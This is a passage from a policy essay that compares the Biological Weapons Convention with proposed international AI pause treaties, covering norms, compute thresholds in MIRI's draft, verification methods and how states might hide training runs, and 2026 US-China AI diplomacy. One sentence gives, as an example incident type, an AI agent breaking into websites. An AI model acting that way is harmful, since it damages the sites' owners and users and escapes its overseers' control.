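The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign that began in September 2025, wants governments to agree on limits that AI developers must not cross. Its supporters have cited the Convention as proof that hostile governments can cooperate, because Cold War rivals negotiated it. One signatory of the call, Ahmet Üzümcü, used to run the organisation that inspects chemical weapons.

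The campaigners' text, *red lines*, asks for limits that are "clear and verifiable", with robust enforcement by the end of 2026. When a reader objected that the Soviet Union had broken the Convention, one campaigner replied that this was why they had mentioned verification. The claim that much of a ban's effect can come from a norm is made by people who study biological weapons, such as Richard Guthrie, rather than by the campaigners, and it would have to be stretched somewhat to cover AI.

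*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that no state has ever used the Convention's withdrawal clause. This is weaker evidence of the norm's strength than it may appear, because a state that cheats on an uninspected treaty has little reason to leave. North Korea, for example, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty after inspectors caught it cheating, but is still a party to the Biological Weapons Convention.

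People's disgust at spreading disease on purpose also helped the norm against biological weapons. People feel no comparable disgust at training a powerful AI model. Even governments that cheated on the Convention denied having biological weapons, whereas governments boast about their AI. Donald Trump, for example, told a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in November 2026 that the United States was "proud to be the world leader in superintelligence", according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*.

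Norms could still form against particular uses of AI, such as letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons. Most people already find that idea frightening, and governments would lose little by renouncing it, whereas a pause would require them to give up something they badly want.

### Promises that nobody checks

In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) studied five security arrangements and concluded that verification is essential. Their main evidence from biological weapons is the Soviet programme, which they say the Convention failed to detect because it relied on states to report on themselves. They expect an AI agreement to need verification too, because AI could have strategic value.

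The Soviet case is good evidence that a huge programme can stay hidden when nobody has a right to look for it. It is weaker evidence that the lack of inspectors caused the cheating, because Moscow had approved the programme's expansion before it signed. The lack of inspectors may have mattered more to the decision to sign, because Moscow could join without stopping. A government could also join an unverified AI pause without intending to stop, and the pause would then slow only the governments that meant to keep it.

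Unverified promises also cause distrust between governments that keep them. The United States was never able to prove to Moscow that it had given up biological weapons. Under an unverified pause, Chinese officials would see huge American data centres still running and would have to take Washington's word that they were only answering customers' questions. American officials would have the same doubts about Chinese data centres.

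Inspectors would not remove all of these doubts. Wasil and colleagues describe the case of Iran, which had accepted nuclear inspections but built secret facilities. An opposition group exposed them in 2002, and international inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. As with the Soviet institutes in 1991, inspectors were most useful after someone told them where to look.

### A technology that governments want

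American officials gave up biological weapons in 1969 partly because they thought the weapons were nearly useless. Hardly anybody thinks this about advanced AI, which companies sell and armed forces want. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

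The comparison may therefore make an AI agreement look easier than it is. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) attributes the Convention's lack of verification to the mix of governments and companies involved, the worldwide spread of research skills, and the dual-use nature of biology. It predicts that military AI will be even harder to verify, because software is intangible and changes quickly, and its civilian and military uses are difficult to separate. It says the hurdle of getting the leading military powers to open up their AI systems currently looks insurmountable.

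Governments have nonetheless limited weapons they valued highly. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit long-range nuclear missiles, which mattered far more to them than germ weapons did. They could do this because each could count the other's missiles, which fits Coe and Vaynman's model. The Soviet government also didn't share the American view that germ weapons were useless. AI's value is a good reason not to copy the Convention, but it doesn't show that every agreement would fail.

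Commercial value may be the bigger obstacle. The Convention let vaccine makers continue their business, but a pause would stop AI companies from developing the products they most want to sell. Scher and colleagues propose letting people keep using existing models and exempting specialised systems such as self-driving cars. They admit that their plan would still mean forgoing useful technology, hurting industry and financial markets, and giving up the American lead.

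### Would AI pass the two tests?

Finished AI models do badly on both of Vaynman and Volpe's tests, distinguishability and integration. Their military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, since the same model can help a bank fix its software and help an army break into an enemy's network. They are also widely integrated, with ministries and companies of every kind already using them. This would put AI in the "dead zone" with biology.

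A pause would avoid part of the first problem, because it would not have to separate military work from civilian work. MIRI's draft bans training runs above a certain size, regardless of who runs them or why. An inspector would need to find out whether a group of chips was training a new model or running an old one, and how much training it had done. These questions are difficult but have numerical answers, whereas an inspector in a vaccine plant has to judge what the owner intends to do with the product.

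Integration is harder to avoid because the data centres that train models also serve customers, possibly including armed forces, and hold private data and trade secrets. The Russian visitors to Pfizer in 1994 might at worst have learned how the company made its drugs, whereas an inspector who copied a model's weights would have the product itself. AI companies therefore have at least as much reason as drug companies to refuse inspections, unless inspectors can check a model without seeing it.

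### What inspectors could check

MIRI's draft treaty relies mainly on controlling AI chips, because large training runs need thousands of them. It divides training runs into three groups by how much compute they use.

| Size of training run | Rule in MIRI's draft |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No restriction |

DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as much compute as the draft would allow. Scher and colleagues set the limit cautiously low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

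Members would also have to find existing chips, using sales records, power consumption, informants and short-notice inspections, and track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At first, inspectors would need constant physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant devices might replace some visits.

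Two years after his nuclear study, Baker and other researchers at RAND and elsewhere published a working paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which divides verification into four checks. Inspectors have to confirm that a declared model came from the training run its developer describes, that it has the properties the rules require, that the known data centres did no other significant work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre. All four checks have to work well, because a cheat would exploit the weakest one.

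The paper proposes six ways of making these checks.

| Method | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of what they run, for confidential analysis | Unsolved security problems; some older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The best versions need new hardware |
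| Sensors | Power meters help to estimate total computing, and inspectors repeat samples of the declared work | Unsolved technical problems; needs separate computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for contradictions | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other states cannot easily check the findings |

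Inspectors can account for computing power somewhat as they do for nuclear material. If a data centre's power use implies 100 units of computing and the owner can explain only 80, inspectors can ask about the other 20. The closest equivalent in biology was the growth medium in Iraq.

Precision would be a problem at large sites. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and its sensors have a 5 per cent margin of error. The operator could hide the work of 5,000 chips, which in 100 days would do about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 17 times the limit in MIRI's draft. A run exactly at the limit would use only 0.3 per cent of the site's capacity over that period, so inspectors would need much better evidence than a power meter provides.

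Baker and colleagues deal with larger runs, in which thousands of chips work for several months. At the same speed per chip, 2,000 chips would do about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in two months. So MIRI would ban some runs that are smaller than the ones these methods are meant to catch.

According to the paper, each method could verify compliance by itself if fully developed. If six methods each had an even chance of catching a violation, and worked independently, together they would miss less than 2 per cent of violations. But a police state could frighten staff away from whistleblower programmes, coach them for interviews and make them harder for spies to recruit. If those three methods always succeeded or failed together, the share of missed violations would rise to about 6 per cent. The first important defector from the huge Soviet programme reached the West 14 years after the Convention took effect.

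Much of the equipment for verifying a pause does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the devices in and near the chips until researchers make substantial progress. Governments could start whistleblower programmes and interviews sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work. In his earlier study, Baker found no known major failure in the strongest nuclear verification systems, though governments spent decades improving them, often after a weaker system had failed.

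### What they would probably miss

A limit of 16 chips would stop an honest laboratory from doing much large-scale training outside a monitored site. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A government that hid 60 groups of 16 chips and linked them could do it in a month. Training across scattered sites is less efficient than using one data centre, but developers are narrowing the gap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) names distributed training and better algorithms as developments that could make verification much harder.

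Better algorithms would undermine a limit on computing even if everyone obeyed it. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so the chip clusters that inspectors have to watch would shrink to a third of their size each year. After three years, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall below one chip to give the same protection. A single discovery can speed this up. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, according to an estimate they cite.

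For this reason they would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier to hide. They think the ban could work because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would interview these people, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would check permitted training runs for unfamiliar methods, which might be evidence of banned research.

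*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could enforce such a ban among states that have signed. It proposes treating companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic as high-risk organisations because of their expertise and resources, but it leaves open which research the ban should cover. That boundary would be very hard to draw. A method that makes a medical model cheaper to train may also make a general-purpose one cheaper, and a researcher can test many ideas on a few chips.

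An AI pause would be more demanding than the Convention because it would need to cover research. Biological weapons still have to be produced after the research is done, so the Convention's negotiators could drop Britain's proposed ban on research and still ban an essential step. An AI pause that allowed research to continue would become less effective every year.

Models that companies have already published would be another gap. A state could keep improving an open-weight model with small amounts of extra training, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that even small-scale use of a frontier model might be dangerous. Inspecting ordinary computers too would be intrusive, and Scher and colleagues doubt that it would be possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

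A verified pause could probably stop the largest and most visible training runs, if governments developed the equipment to verify it and let inspectors in. It would do much less to limit small runs and research. The pause might still be very valuable if dangerous models need enormous data centres for years to come, but much less so if a new method made them cheap to train.

### Who would keep the power?

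MIRI's draft would give control to an Executive Council with the United States and China as its first members. Other states could join the council later, but Scher and colleagues want few governments to have a say in changing the rules, so that the treaty can adapt quickly. This would avoid the deadlocks caused by the Convention's consensus rule, but it would also leave most countries with less influence over an AI treaty than a small state like Togo has over the Convention.

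The council would have trouble if one of its two founders cheated, as the Soviet Union did under the Convention. The draft supports independent checks by both countries, so each could at least gather its own evidence. But sanctions that might stop a small state would be much less likely to stop either founder.

Poorer countries could object that a pause would preserve existing inequalities. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it would put the leading powers under the same limits as everyone else, but they would keep their existing models, engineers and data centres, and the draft would deny chips to states that did not join. President Xi Jinping warned in July 2026 that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He was promoting open-source AI, but his complaint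 resembles importing countries' complaints about export controls and Article X.

Something like the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on biological exports, is already forming for AI. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable. One of the partners was India, once a critic of the Australia Group. Countries outside such a group may well see safety rules as another way to exclude them.

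Scher and colleagues consider the related objection that a pause would help authoritarian governments. They concede that tracking researchers and centralising chips could be abused, but argue that the present course is more dangerous because if a company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people would hold unprecedented power. They suggest narrow legal powers, multilateral control and openness as safeguards. Baker and colleagues would limit inspections to large-scale computing and require several parties to approve any enforcement.

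This reply is persuasive only to someone who expects superintelligence fairly soon. A government that doesn't expect that would be weighing new surveillance powers against a danger it doesn't believe in. The reply also gives a country like Nigeria little reason to trust a council of two.

Sharing the benefits would be a more direct answer. MIRI's draft suggests offering members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and Wasil and colleagues note that the nuclear and chemical agencies help their members with peaceful technology. An AI treaty could avoid the vagueness of Article X by promising a specific amount of computing time. According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors could also check that a country was supplying the particular model it had promised to share.

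### What governments have agreed to

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on AI risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the next meeting was due by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, in which the White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese government called them an AI dialogue.

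An incident channel would fall short of verification. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree which incidents were serious enough to share. He gave the example of an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

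If both governments required such reports, they would collect information that a later agreement could use, much as Baker recommended. But the reports would cover accidents rather than chips or training runs. The Convention's own reports and consultations show that such exchanges settle little when nobody can check what a state says.

In the United States, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on 29 September that covers internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as a promise to "self-police". It is voluntary, and courts could not enforce it. The audits could give companies some practice in letting outsiders examine their work, but the accord does not limit what they may build, and it does not bind foreign companies.

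Before the next summit, Bessent said the talks with China were meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models and keep human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance, a news aggregator, reported in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) that they had agreed on "minimum guardrails", a phrase that could mean almost anything. Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI chips. On the day of the meeting, Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

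The Straits Times reported that, according to Bessent, the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. This rule doesn't require either country to give up any AI models or chips, which probably made it easier to accept. It would be very hard to check, because an outsider could not tell whether an officer had considered a machine's recommendation or simply approved it.

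Diplomats in Geneva were discussing similar weapons that month under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. That convention restricts arms such as landmines and also works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Its members agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person's decision. Anews reported that they did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, although 163 states had called for negotiations on an instrument the month before in a General Assembly committee, where a majority was enough.

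The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. The government experts who develop the instrument will recommend whether it should be binding, and any member can then reject their advice.
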